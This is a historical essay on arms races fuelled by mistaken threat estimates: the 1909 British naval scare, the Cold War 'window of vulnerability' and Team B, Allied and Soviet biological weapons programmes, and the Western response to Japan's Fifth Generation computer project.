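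According to Seligmann, Germany had ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 and did not have 21 until after the First World War had begun. Even the earlier forecast of 13 was too high. Counts for that spring can differ slightly because two ships were officially due on 8 April, according to Hansard (1910), the record of parliamentary debates.

### Right about the orders, wrong about the ships

The Admiralty's information was good. At the end of March 1909, Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament that two shipyards had been promised contracts the previous autumn. He said this had secured a better price, and that one yard had started early to avoid laying off workers. The German navy still expected the ships 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909, and neither entered service early.

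German yards in fact took between 36 and 40 months to finish a large ship. The naval office made hasty design changes and held inspections late, and a single combine made almost all the armour plate and rarely delivered it on time. British visitors had accurately described the excellent shipyards and gun factories, but the delays arose elsewhere. Little in the Admiralty's surviving papers suggests that it knew about these delays.

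Reginald McKenna, First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister responsible for the navy), later described another misreading to Parliament. According to Hansard (1911), the German budget had included unusually large first payments on the new ships because the ships were more expensive, but the Admiralty had taken the payments as a sign of faster building.

London had received a correct explanation for Germany's early shipbuilding before the alarm began. Philip Dumas, Heath's predecessor in Berlin, later said he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that Germany was starting ships early to give its yards work during a slump. Such recollections are suspect, but a letter from that month supports this one. In it, Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, told McKenna of a report that the Germans would lay down an extra dreadnought because of "slackness of work in German dockyards".

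The Admiralty gave this explanation little weight during the crisis. Tirpitz had been caught ordering ships ahead of schedule, which he had always denied, and Fisher saw no reason to trust him about completion dates. "We must have a large margin against lying", he wrote. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, judged the threat by what the Germans could do if the need arose, whatever they said they intended. This was a reasonable way to decide how large a safety margin Britain needed. But it made 17 and 21 worst-case estimates, and the public took them as the danger Britain would probably face in 1912.

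### The arms makers

Many accounts of the scare feature H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, which stood to gain from naval orders. In May 1906 he told the government that Krupp was greatly expanding its plant. Three years later, feeling that the Admiralty had treated him badly, he described his role in letters to *The Times*. His story became an issue in the January 1910 election, and a Royal Commission on the arms trade examined it again in 1935.

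Seligmann shows that the Admiralty neither trusted Mulliner nor needed his information. An officer who read his 1906 letter wrote that confirmation from "an unprejudiced source" was desirable. The navy had known about Krupp's expansion since 1905, and when Mulliner wrote again in 1908, Slade remarked that Mulliner was only confirming what the attachés had been reporting.

The officer's objection also applies to Dawson, whose firm made guns and warships and would profit from British orders as Mulliner's would. Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because he had been a naval officer. Dawson was right that work had begun early in Danzig. He also reported that Krupp was buying unusually large amounts of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, and the Admiralty took this as further evidence of fast shipbuilding. An arms firm therefore contributed to the alarm, although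 Heath had raised it before Dawson went to Germany.

In June 1912 *The Economist* remarked that annual panics had become "an element of success" in the armaments trade (the article is in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive), but profiting from a scare is not evidence of having started it. McKenna had nothing obvious to gain. He was a former Treasury minister known for opposing military spending, and he damaged that reputation by threatening to resign unless he got the ships. An admiral on the Board of Admiralty gave the same forecasts of 17 and 21 in a private letter to another officer, whom he had no reason to mislead.

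### From four ships to eight

Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. For 1909 McKenna asked for six. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Winston Churchill, the president of the Board of Trade, offered four and proposed to consider two more in 1910. The cabinet argued for months while the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The cabinet "finally compromised on eight", as Churchill put it in his 1923 memoir *The World Crisis*.

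The government approved the eight ships in two stages, which helps to show how much the forecast mattered. In March 1909 it asked Parliament to fund four ships and to let it order four more if necessary. On 16 March the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, said the government wanted this power only because Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts in 1912 instead of 13. On 29 March McKenna told Parliament that it now appeared certain, according to the German government, that Germany would not have even 13 until the end of 1912. In July the government decided to build the second four anyway. Hansard records that when the MP Robert Harcourt asked in 1911 what had led to this decision, McKenna put off answering until a later debate.

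Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* records the reasons McKenna had given when he announced the decision. Italy and Austria had each announced a programme of four dreadnoughts. Germany had laid down 11 large armoured ships to Britain's eight over the previous three years, and Britain would eventually lose its lead if it merely kept pace from then on. He also still insisted that the only possible explanation for Germany's early start on one ship was that it wanted to finish the ship as soon as possible. By 1911 he accepted that the Germans had acted for reasons of finance and labour.

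The false forecast therefore mattered most in March, when it helped McKenna persuade the cabinet to give him the power to order eight ships, though influential ministers wanted only four. By July he had other reasons for building the eight, some of them sound, and much of the public expected them. If ministers had known Germany's true schedule in March, they would probably have adopted something like Churchill and Lloyd George's plan. In that case, the mistake brought forward up to four ships by about a year.

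When war came in 1914, the extra ships looked wise. Britain by then had 20 completed dreadnoughts, according to History of War. Churchill, who had become First Lord of the Admiralty in 1911, wrote that he welcomed "with open arms" the ships he had once opposed. He thought that he and Lloyd George had been "strictly right" about the facts and figures, since Britain's margin in 1912 was ample and there were no secret German dreadnoughts. But he thought they had been "absolutely wrong in relation to the deep tides of destiny".

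Both judgements can be true, because the forecast was about 1912 and the war began in 1914. But Britain could have ordered the same ships in 1910 or 1911 and still had them in time for the war. The scare improved Britain's position in 1914 only if ministers would otherwise have kept ordering too few ships. That is plausible, since they had cut their programmes in the years before the scare while Germany was increasing its own. The argument for haste is weaker because, by Churchill's account, five of the eight ships came too late for the "danger year" of 1912.

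### The window of vulnerability

In the 1970s both superpowers armed their ICBMs with multiple warheads that could each hit a different target. An attacker with single-warhead missiles needed at least one for every enemy missile it hoped to destroy, but a missile with ten warheads could in theory destroy several in their silos. By the late 1970s a common assumption in American discussions was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing only 210 of its 1,400. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles would carry about two warheads for every American silo.

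Such an attack would leave the United States with many nuclear weapons in submarines and bombers. American intelligence judged that either force alone could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value. The people who were alarmed replied that only American ICBMs could attack Soviet silos. A president who had lost them, they argued, could still destroy Soviet cities but would not dare to, because the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. Soviet leaders who knew this might take greater risks around the world, even if they never attacked.

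The period of danger became known as the "window of vulnerability". It was supposed to open in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be accurate enough, and to close later in the decade, when new American missiles would be ready.

### Why accuracy decides whether a silo survives

A missile silo is built to withstand enormous pressure, so even a nuclear warhead has to explode close by to destroy it. The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the warhead's power, so halving the distance by which warheads miss helps about as much as making them eight times more powerful. Soviet missiles were large and carried powerful warheads, but the number of silos they could destroy depended mainly on their accuracy.

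Engineers usually measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle around the target within which half the arriving warheads land. For the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s, the midpoint of American intelligence estimates was 250 metres, while the midpoint of Soviet planners' estimates from their own tests was 375 metres. If a warhead destroys a silo by landing within 300 metres, an illustrative distance, and 15 percent of warheads fail to arrive, two warheads have about a 78 percent chance of destroying the silo using the American figure and about a 52 percent chance using the Soviet one.

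The Soviet figures come from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party official in charge of the defence industry. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares them with American estimates. A smaller radius means a more accurate missile.

| Soviet missiles | American estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First missiles with independently targeted warheads, deployed from 1974 | 470 m, then about 400 m after 1976 | 650–700 m |
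| Improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–400 m |

The real difference may have been larger. The Soviet Union tested its missiles over about 6,300 kilometres, but American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away, and missiles generally become less accurate over longer distances. Podvig lacked the test details needed to correct for this.

The National Intelligence Estimate for 1981 judged that a well-executed Soviet attack, with two warheads for each silo, could already destroy about 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman missiles, and could destroy about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculated that even in 1991 the Soviet Union could barely destroy the share estimated for 1981. It did not decide to develop missiles with an accuracy of 220 metres until 1983, and it first deployed them in 1988. Podvig's model is simple, but it agrees with the official results when he uses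 the agencies' own assumptions about accuracy and warhead power. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the missiles rather than the method of calculation.

Podvig concludes that the window of vulnerability did not exist and that the Soviet Union never had the ability to destroy most of the Minuteman force. His own figure for 1991 contradicts the second claim, but the argument that a president would be helpless depended on the United States losing almost all its ICBMs. If half of the 1,000 Minutemen had survived, it would still have had hundreds of missiles to attack Soviet silos.

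### Team B

In May 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, approved an experiment in which outside experts would examine the agencies' secret evidence and write competing assessments. Wohlstetter's 1974 articles on American underestimates had helped prompt it. One panel studied missile accuracy. Another, under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet aims and became the best known. "Team B" can mean either Pipes's panel or the whole exercise.

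Team B pushed the official estimate of Soviet missile accuracy in the wrong direction. The agencies had already overrated the missiles in service, putting their accuracy at 470 metres, but they did not expect a serious threat to American silos until the mid-to-late 1980s. That forecast was much closer to the truth than what they believed a few years later. After Team B challenged them, they began to assume an accuracy of about 400 metres.

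That revision made little difference by itself. The larger mistake followed in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles. According to Podvig, American intelligence apparently mistook them for the next generation, which it had not expected until the 1980s, and credited them with that generation's accuracy. The agencies seem to have made this mistake on their own, although Team B had made it harder for them to argue that the Soviet threat was still years away.

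Team B also influenced how the agencies described Soviet intentions. In later estimates, the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union rejected the idea of mutual deterrence and wanted to be able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". In 2003 Pipes still maintained that the evidence had proved his panel right about Soviet strategy. He was partly right, since Soviet military doctrine did emphasise attack if war came. But a government can plan to win a nuclear war and still want very much to avoid one, and his panel did not clearly distinguish the two. The panel also thought the Soviet Union would probably have produced about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true number that year was 235.

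### What the alarmed side had right

The Soviet build-up was large and fast. By the end of the 1970s the Soviet Union had nearly 500 missiles carrying more than 3,000 independently targeted warheads, while the American ICBM force had about 2,200 warheads. Soviet accuracy was also improving quickly, and predictions that American silos would become more vulnerable were correct.

The agencies wrongly assumed that this growth would continue. By the early 1970s, Soviet planners had decided to increase their ICBM warheads to between 6,200 and 6,500 by the early 1980s and then hold the number there. In 1981 and 1982 American intelligence still predicted about 10,000 by 1988, assuming that the Soviet Union would not observe the limits in SALT II, a 1979 arms control treaty.

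Podvig also argues that Soviet leaders wanted a force that could retaliate after an attack, and had no plan to strike first. They spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and radiation-resistant electronics. Between 1978 and 1980 they tested a warhead that could steer itself towards its target, which would have made their missiles much more accurate, and then shelved it. The decision to shelve it is the best evidence for his view. The spending on protection is less conclusive, because a state that planned to fight a long nuclear war would also want its missiles to survive. The documents are better evidence of what the missiles could do than of what Soviet leaders wanted.

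### MX and Trident II

The fear helped to justify two new American missiles that could threaten Soviet silos, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident II. President Carter's plan to move the MX among thousands of shelters was a direct response to the fear, since Soviet planners would not have known which shelters to attack. The fear was also part of the background to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence.

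In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It nevertheless recommended building the MX and putting it in Minuteman silos, and the United States eventually deployed 50 there. Using those silos would have made little sense if the main purpose of the MX had been to escape vulnerable silos. Its supporters also wanted a missile that could destroy Soviet silos, and the MX could do that from a Minuteman silo if it survived long enough to be fired. Trident II fits the original fear better, because a submarine can threaten enemy silos while hidden at sea.

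Soviet silos were much easier to destroy than American intelligence believed. It thought they could withstand pressures of at least 5,000 pounds per square inch, but the strongest could withstand only 1,500, and about 40 percent of the silos no more than 150. Podvig estimates that in 1979 about 300 of the Soviet Union's 1,400 ICBMs would have been available to retaliate after an American first strike, roughly 40 percent fewer than American intelligence thought. The number available to retaliate fell as the United States deployed more accurate missiles.

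## Biological weapons and suspected secret programmes

A biological weapons programme is much harder to observe than a build-up of missiles or battleships. American satellites eventually showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had, and German battleships were easy to count once they were afloat. Biological weapons research can use the same kinds of laboratory as vaccine research, and a country preparing to defend itself against a biological attack has to study how an enemy would carry one out. A government that suspects a rival may therefore never find conclusive evidence, and a rival without a programme may be unable to prove that it has none.

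### Reports of German preparations

Germany's enemies had some reason for suspicion, because German agents had tried to infect horses and cattle bound for the Allies during the First World War. In 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed published what he said were secret German records. According to Airminded's *The Wickham Steed affair in popular culture*, the records described German agents releasing harmless microbes around the Paris Metro and the London Underground as an experiment. Hansard (1934) records that Stanley Baldwin told Parliament the German government had denied the story. Nobody proved the documents genuine.

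In July 1940 Britain set up a biological weapons research unit beside its chemical weapons centre at Porton Down. Erhard Geissler and Jeanne Guillemin write in *German flooding of the Pontine Marshes in World War II* that the government justified the unit by the supposed German threat and wanted to be able to retaliate. In Canada the main advocate of such research was Frederick Banting, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering insulin. Press for Conversion! (2002), a campaign magazine, quotes a book that blames his advocacy on an "obsessive belief" that the "Hun" threatened civilisation. If that is fair, he feared Germany in general and may have had no specific belief about its biological weapons research.

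The United States was slower to worry. In 1940, scientists meeting at the National Institute of Health generally thought that germ warfare did not pose a significant threat to the country. In October 1941 Henry Stimson, the war secretary, asked the National Academy of Sciences to reassess the threat, and in February 1942 its committee reported that such warfare was feasible. The committee thought it wise to assume that any method that seemed to offer an advantage "will be vigorously employed" by a nation at war. This argument required no intelligence about Germany and would have applied equally to any enemy.

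Stimson wrote to President Roosevelt in April 1942 that biological warfare was "dirty business" but that the country had to be prepared. He suggested giving the work to a civilian agency, partly so that the public would not suspect the War Department of planning to use germs. He also admitted that the agency would learn how to attack, because preparing a proper defence required studying the means of offence. Roosevelt approved in May. George Merck, who ran a large drug company, led the new agency, the War Research Service.

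Merck's secret report to the war secretary, *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, describes the search for evidence of enemy programmes, which the novelist John P. Marquand directed. He collected so little that the agency suspected that the intelligence services did not know what to look for. The Army sent instructions to its attachés and overseas commanders, and when these produced nothing more, Marquand went abroad himself. Another officer then toured the theatres of war, and doctors began testing prisoners' blood to see whether the enemy had immunised them against germs it might use. Each failure to find anything led to a wider search, though it might also have been taken as a reason to lower the estimate of the danger.

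In December 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, America's wartime intelligence agency, warned of possible German plans to use biological weapons, perhaps by loading them on missiles aimed at Britain. A committee under Merck found the intelligence "meager and inconclusive". But Allied research had shown such an attack was feasible, so the War Research Service asked the Army to speed up its protective work and urged the War Department to take more responsibility for the programme. In June 1944 Roosevelt gave the department full control.

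According to *The Living Weapon*, a television documentary, Winston Churchill ordered half a million small anthrax bombs from the United States, which began converting an Indiana munitions factory to fill the order. The American programme had cost $60 million by August 1945. A newspaper report in Papers Past's *Germ Warfare* shows that in January 1946 the government told the public the work had been prompted by information about enemy scientists secretly preparing germs for war. Merck's secret account suggests that this information was much weaker than the public statement implied.

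### Hitler's ban

During the 1930s, German and Soviet intelligence each warned of the other country's supposed biological weapons, according to *On the Brink of Bacteriological War*. After occupying France in 1940, the Germans discovered that the French really had been working on such weapons. In April 1942, German intelligence wrongly reported that the British and Americans were preparing to attack Germany with potato beetles and cattle ticks. Hitler responded by forbidding preparations for bacterial warfare and demanding "extreme efforts" on defence.

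Hitler gave much the same answer that October, after reports of Soviet plans. Heinrich Kliewe, the bacteriologist in charge of the subject, argued that enemy programmes were an imminent threat and that Germany could not retaliate unless it prepared weapons of its own, but Hitler still refused. When the Germans heard that Soviet troops had been vaccinated against plague, they sent a million doses of vaccine to the Stalingrad front. Like the Americans who tested prisoners' blood, they saw immunisation as a possible sign of a planned biological attack, although an army that feared one would also immunise its soldiers.

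Kliewe was wrong about some details but right that Germany's enemies had biological weapons programmes. Yet this correct belief did not lead Germany to speed up its own programme. Hitler opposed biological weapons, for reasons that remain unclear. Geissler and Guillemin suggest that he had an extreme aversion to germs and feared retaliation. American naval intelligence concluded in 1947 that his opposition had limited the German programme more than any lack of ability among his scientists.

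By late 1944, American intelligence officers were increasingly sure that the German biological weapons threat was imaginary. After the war, the Alsos mission, which also investigated the German atomic project, confirmed that Germany had no such capability.

Historians still disagree about the purpose of an insect research institute that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, founded at Dachau in 1942. Geissler concluded in 1999 that Hitler's ban had ruled out offensive work, and The Trench's *Debunking the myth of Nazi mosquito-borne biological weapons* defends his research. Klaus Reinhardt, a biologist, suspects that the institute did study offensive weapons. He told National Geographic (2014) that any surviving evidence is probably the least incriminating. He may be right, but the same argument could justify suspicion however little evidence anyone found. Geissler and Guillemin report that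 the institute's director discussed offensive possibilities with the official who coordinated civilian defence research. Even if Reinhardt is right, Germany never tried to match what the Allies had, as Scientific American's *The Nazis' Biowarfare Program at Dachau* points out.

The Allied programmes pass the first three tests for a mistaken race, at least with respect to Germany. Officials recorded their fear at the time, Germany had no serious offensive programme, and the Allies spent heavily. There is good evidence that the warning of December 1943 sped up the work, since Merck connects the two directly. The evidence that a false belief about Germany led the Americans to begin is weaker, because the scientists who recommended the programme relied on what an enemy might do, and Japan was in fact developing biological weapons.

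### Japan and the Geneva Protocol

American investigators found after the war that Japan's biological weapons work had gone well beyond what their intelligence had suggested. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, ran Unit 731 in Japanese-controlled China. Its experiments killed at least 3,000 people, and Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities. The Allies had underestimated this programme while overestimating Germany's. Better intelligence would have removed much of Britain's reason for its own programme, but given the United States a stronger reason to prepare at least a defence.

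According to an often repeated story, Ishii became interested in germ weapons because the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war. He supposedly reasoned that Western governments would not have bothered to ban a weapon that did not work. The dates are consistent with this story but don't prove it. A table published by A.T. Still University puts the start of Japan's programme in 1932, but it also dates the first French programme to 1922 and the Soviet one to 1926, so Ishii could have got the idea from foreign research or from sabotage during the First World War.

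Even if the story is true, the Japanese programme would fail the test of belief. Ishii would have learned from the ban that germ weapons might be effective, not that a rival was about to get them first. He could also have suspected a rival, because the Protocol still allowed countries to develop and produce the weapons, but the story includes no sign that he did.

### Nixon's decision

The American biological weapons programme seemed likely to end after 1945, but unconfirmed reports of Soviet research helped save it. Bill Patrick, who worked at Camp Detrick, its main centre, recalled that he and his colleagues "felt very strongly" that the Soviet Union had a powerful programme. The military made plans without knowing whether this was true. The Soviet Union did have a programme, and the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg dates Soviet work on biological weapons to 1928 in slides published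 by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a review of the American biological weapons programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Nixon's advisers raised objections that did not depend on what the Soviet Union was doing. Meselson argued that the United States did not need germ weapons because it already had nuclear ones, and that it was foolish for a rich country to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. The advisers added that the weapons did not keep well, depended on the weather and might get out of control.

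On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons. He was under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, and the pathologist Martin Furmanski describes the decision as an easy concession to Nixon's critics. The United States had finished destroying its stocks by mid-1971 and then converted its main research and production sites to other uses.

In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site verification from the British draft, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union declared that it had no biological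 weapons.

### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. The programme eventually included five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of the civilian sites belonged to Biopreparat, officially a pharmaceutical organisation.

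According to Leitenberg, Biopreparat institutes used civilian research as their public cover, and about 15 percent of their work really was civilian. Staff with some clearance were told that the secret part was defensive. Only those with the highest clearance, 30 of the 4,200 employees at one institute, officially knew that it was offensive. Others may have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, thought that only a complete innocent could have failed to understand the work's purpose.

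Soviet officials told scientists at the military institutes about the treaty, but said that the Americans were breaking it and that the scientists' job was to defend the Motherland. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about the treaty. KGB officers sometimes briefed them on the American threat but never presented evidence. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the treaty's articles that said what it prohibited.

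On 15 May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memorandum on the Soviet programme, which included the claim that the United States was doing the same. The National Security Archive later published a translation. When Western leaders confronted Gorbachev, he denied that the Soviet Union had biological weapons and said he had heard that their countries did.

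Soviet officials may not have believed what they said in these statements. The Soviet Union had accused the United States of germ warfare in Korea, a charge that Central Committee documents from 1953 describe as fraudulent. Officials who knew this could have repeated a convenient accusation without believing it. The scientists who heard it from the KGB were less able to check it and had more reason to want it to be true.

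### American deception

Some of the false information about American weapons came from the United States. In Operation Shocker, an American soldier, Joseph Cassidy, pretended to spy for Moscow for 21 years. The writer David Wise told C-SPAN that Cassidy passed on 45,000 pages of secret documents, with the FBI controlling what he handed over. The operation mainly concerned chemical weapons. Penguin Random House's summary of Wise's book *Cassidy's Run* (2000) suggests that the operation could have spurred Moscow to develop a more powerful nerve gas. Leitenberg notes that some of the documents were about a biological toxin.

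American intelligence also ran a deception about biological weapons, using Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States, and several other channels. At first it tried to mislead Moscow about which germs the Americans had chosen to work on. After Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons, it also told Moscow that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive programme.

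The operation lasted until mid-1971, when the FBI described it to a group of State Department officials and one of them alerted the National Security Council. Leitenberg asks how the Americans then ended it. If the agents stopped mentioning the subject, Soviet intelligence was left with the false story. If they took the story back, they had to explain how they had got it wrong, which could have made Moscow suspicious of them.

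Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). But they claim only that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped its own programme.

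Their caution is justified. The timing is consistent with the deception having had an influence, since the Central Committee approved the expansion within months of the deception's end. Yet Leitenberg found no trace of the false reports in the available Politburo documents or in any account of the 1971 decision, and none of his informants had heard of them. Soviet intelligence would have shown such reports to very few people, so they could still have influenced the decision. By contrast, CIA papers from the time of Khrushchev's missile bluff show that analysts accepted his claims.

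### Why Moscow expanded

The expansion began with a proposal from four scientists, including the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. In 1971 they wrote to the Central Committee that new methods in biology could produce advances in weapons that the old ones had not. Leitenberg thinks they mainly wanted money for molecular genetics. German physicists had used the prospect of an atomic bomb in much the same way in 1942. The Defence Ministry, which was supposed to receive the new weapons, was unenthusiastic and partly kept to its older methods. Its reluctance is good evidence that the armed forces did not start the expansion, although the scientists must have had powerful supporters. Leitenberg infers, but cannot document, that these included the commission that supervised Soviet weapons development.

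Soviet leaders may also have seen a chance to become the only major power with biological weapons. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected, said that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the Defence Ministry had a purely cynical attitude to the treaty. On this explanation, Moscow cheated because it believed that Nixon was telling the truth. But nobody has established what the weapons were for. Leitenberg knows of no plan for using them, considers the delivery systems weak and cannot say what the targets were. He thinks the programme may have been a case of weapons procurement "run amok", which would fit a programme proposed by scientists better than one planned by the military.

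It is also plausible that the Soviet suspicion was sincere. The Soviet Union had known about American field tests since 1949, so its belief in an American programme had been correct for twenty years. Its intelligence service would not readily take a president's word that the programme was over, especially if its own government was willing to lie in the same position. But Soviet officials who feared a hidden programme should have been eager to look for it, and when the Americans invited senior officials to visit the converted sites, they responded with disdain.

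Probably no single belief explains the expansion. Ovchinnikov could have wanted laboratories while some leaders wanted a monopoly and others assumed the Americans were cheating. The Soviet programme clearly passes two of the four tests, since the American offensive programme had ended and the Soviet one grew enormously. It only partly passes the test of belief, because most of the recorded accusations of American cheating were made to staff or foreigners after the 1971 decision. It fails the test of cause, because the best-documented reason for that decision is the scientists' ambition. The talk of American cheating may have helped keep people working more than it prompted the expansion.

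### What inspections could settle

By the late 1970s the United States correctly suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials covered up the cause. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Americans were harming the treaty or destroying détente. Western governments learned the full size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989 and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected in 1992.

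The Soviet Union had hidden dozens of its own institutes for so long that a Soviet official had little reason to be reassured by a converted laboratory in Maryland. A visit could have shown that the United States had stopped offensive work there, but not that it had no other site. More visits and more open records would have made a secret programme seem less likely, but could not have ruled one out. American intelligence had also made the true account harder to believe by spreading false reports through Polyakov.

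Western inspectors began visiting Soviet sites in 1991, when their hosts still lied to them about what the sites were for. In September 1992 Russia admitted the violation and promised access to its military sites. Visits over the next two years confirmed what the Americans and British had believed. But the agreement was reciprocal, and Russian negotiators demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also insisted on settling definitions and procedures before anyone could enter the Defence Ministry's sites. The arrangement had collapsed by 1996.

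A country may refuse inspections to protect defensive research or commercial secrets, even though refusing looks like evidence of guilt. In 2001 the United States, which had given up its own biological weapons three decades earlier, rejected a draft protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

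## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the Western response

Japan announced its plan for a new kind of computer at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, with foreign delegations in the audience. The plan relied on artificial intelligence and on parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. Gordon Bell, an American computer designer, called it bold in *Microelectronic Competitiveness* (1985). Within about three years of the announcement, the United States, Britain and the European Community had started programmes of their own, partly because they feared Japan would take over the computer industry. They were competing mainly for a market, although the Defense Department ran the American government's programme.

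### What Japan set out to build

Engineers grouped computers into generations by their components. The first used vacuum tubes, the second transistors and the third integrated circuits, and by the late 1970s American firms could put an entire processor on one chip. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) proposed to skip ahead to a fifth generation, which would reason about knowledge as well as process data. The ministry also wanted Japanese engineers to stop copying foreign designs and produce an advance of their own.

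The designers chose to build the machines and their software around logic programming, in which a person supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, instead of following steps that the person has written out. Because a computer can often test several rules at the same time, the designers hoped that many processors working in parallel would make this reasoning fast enough to be useful.

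In 1982, MITI set up a research institute in Tokyo known as ICOT. It began with about 40 researchers, mostly on loan from Japanese electronics companies, and later had about 100. Over ten years the project spent just over 50 billion yen, about $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate.

By 1992 ICOT had working prototypes, the largest with 512 processors, and an operating system and programming languages to run on them. It had also advanced the theory of logic programming on parallel machines. But it had not built a computer that could reason or converse like a person, and there was no commercial market for its machines. Ordinary mass-produced microprocessors had improved so quickly that specialised logic machines offered buyers little advantage.

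### The alarm in America

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck made the best-known case for alarm in their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that Japan was about to take a decisive lead in artificial intelligence, which Americans had invented, and that the United States needed an equally coherent effort. A magazine version of their argument (Feigenbaum and McCorduck 1984) opened with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu's advice that knowledge is power.

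Feigenbaum took the same message to Congress. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the American programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) quote him telling a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". He suggested that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, could lead part of the American response. DARPA had long funded his work, and two companies he had helped to found later won contracts under its new programme. He may still have been sincere, but many other computer scientists thought he was exaggerating and compared him to Chicken Little.

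Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that Japanese firms would take American advances in chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence and bring them to market first. He wrote to the heads of computer companies and visited the Pentagon's scientific advisers.

This fear had some basis. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within about a decade, and had already beaten them in much of consumer electronics. But memory chips already existed, and Japanese factories had learned to make them well and cheaply. Nobody yet knew how to make a machine that reasoned, so Japan's manufacturing skill was much weaker evidence that it would be first to sell one.

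### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies began organising in early 1982, when William Norris, chairman of Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida. Roland and Shiman attribute the meeting partly to Dertouzos's warnings. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium in which competing firms paid for joint research. Nineteen companies had joined by the time it opened in September 1983, and MCC spent $300 million over the next eight years. Firms that paid for a project got a three-year lead in using the results, according to *Cooperation is key*, an interview with MCC's president, Bobby Inman.

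Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA, found the Japanese project useful when cities were competing to host MCC. He drew attention to America's "supposed second-place status" in the race for a fifth-generation computer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inman to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort*. Joint research by competitors could break antitrust law, and fear of Japan helped the companies with this problem too. An aide to Senator John Glenn told the Multinational Monitor (1984) that such ventures had become "a matter of survival" in high technology. Later that year Congress cut by two-thirds the damages that companies could face for joint research.

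Britain sent officials, academics and businessmen to the Tokyo conference. A committee under John Alvey, head of research at British Telecom, then proposed a national programme, which the government approved in April 1983. According to Hansard, the committee put the cost at about £350 million over five years and wanted the state to pay 90 percent of some industrial projects. Ministers agreed to pay only half, because they feared that companies with less of their own money at stake would not be committed. The government's total share was £200 million, of which it had allocated £133 million to 192 projects by July 1985, according to Hansard.

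The Alvey programme was odd for Margaret Thatcher's government, which opposed picking industrial winners. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) tries to explain how the government came to spend so much on a few chosen technologies. Fear of Japan is probably part of the reason, since it let ministers treat the spending as a response to an emergency. But Britain also had older problems to solve. *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, in The Scientist, blames earlier delays on battles between government departments and hostility between academic and industrial researchers.

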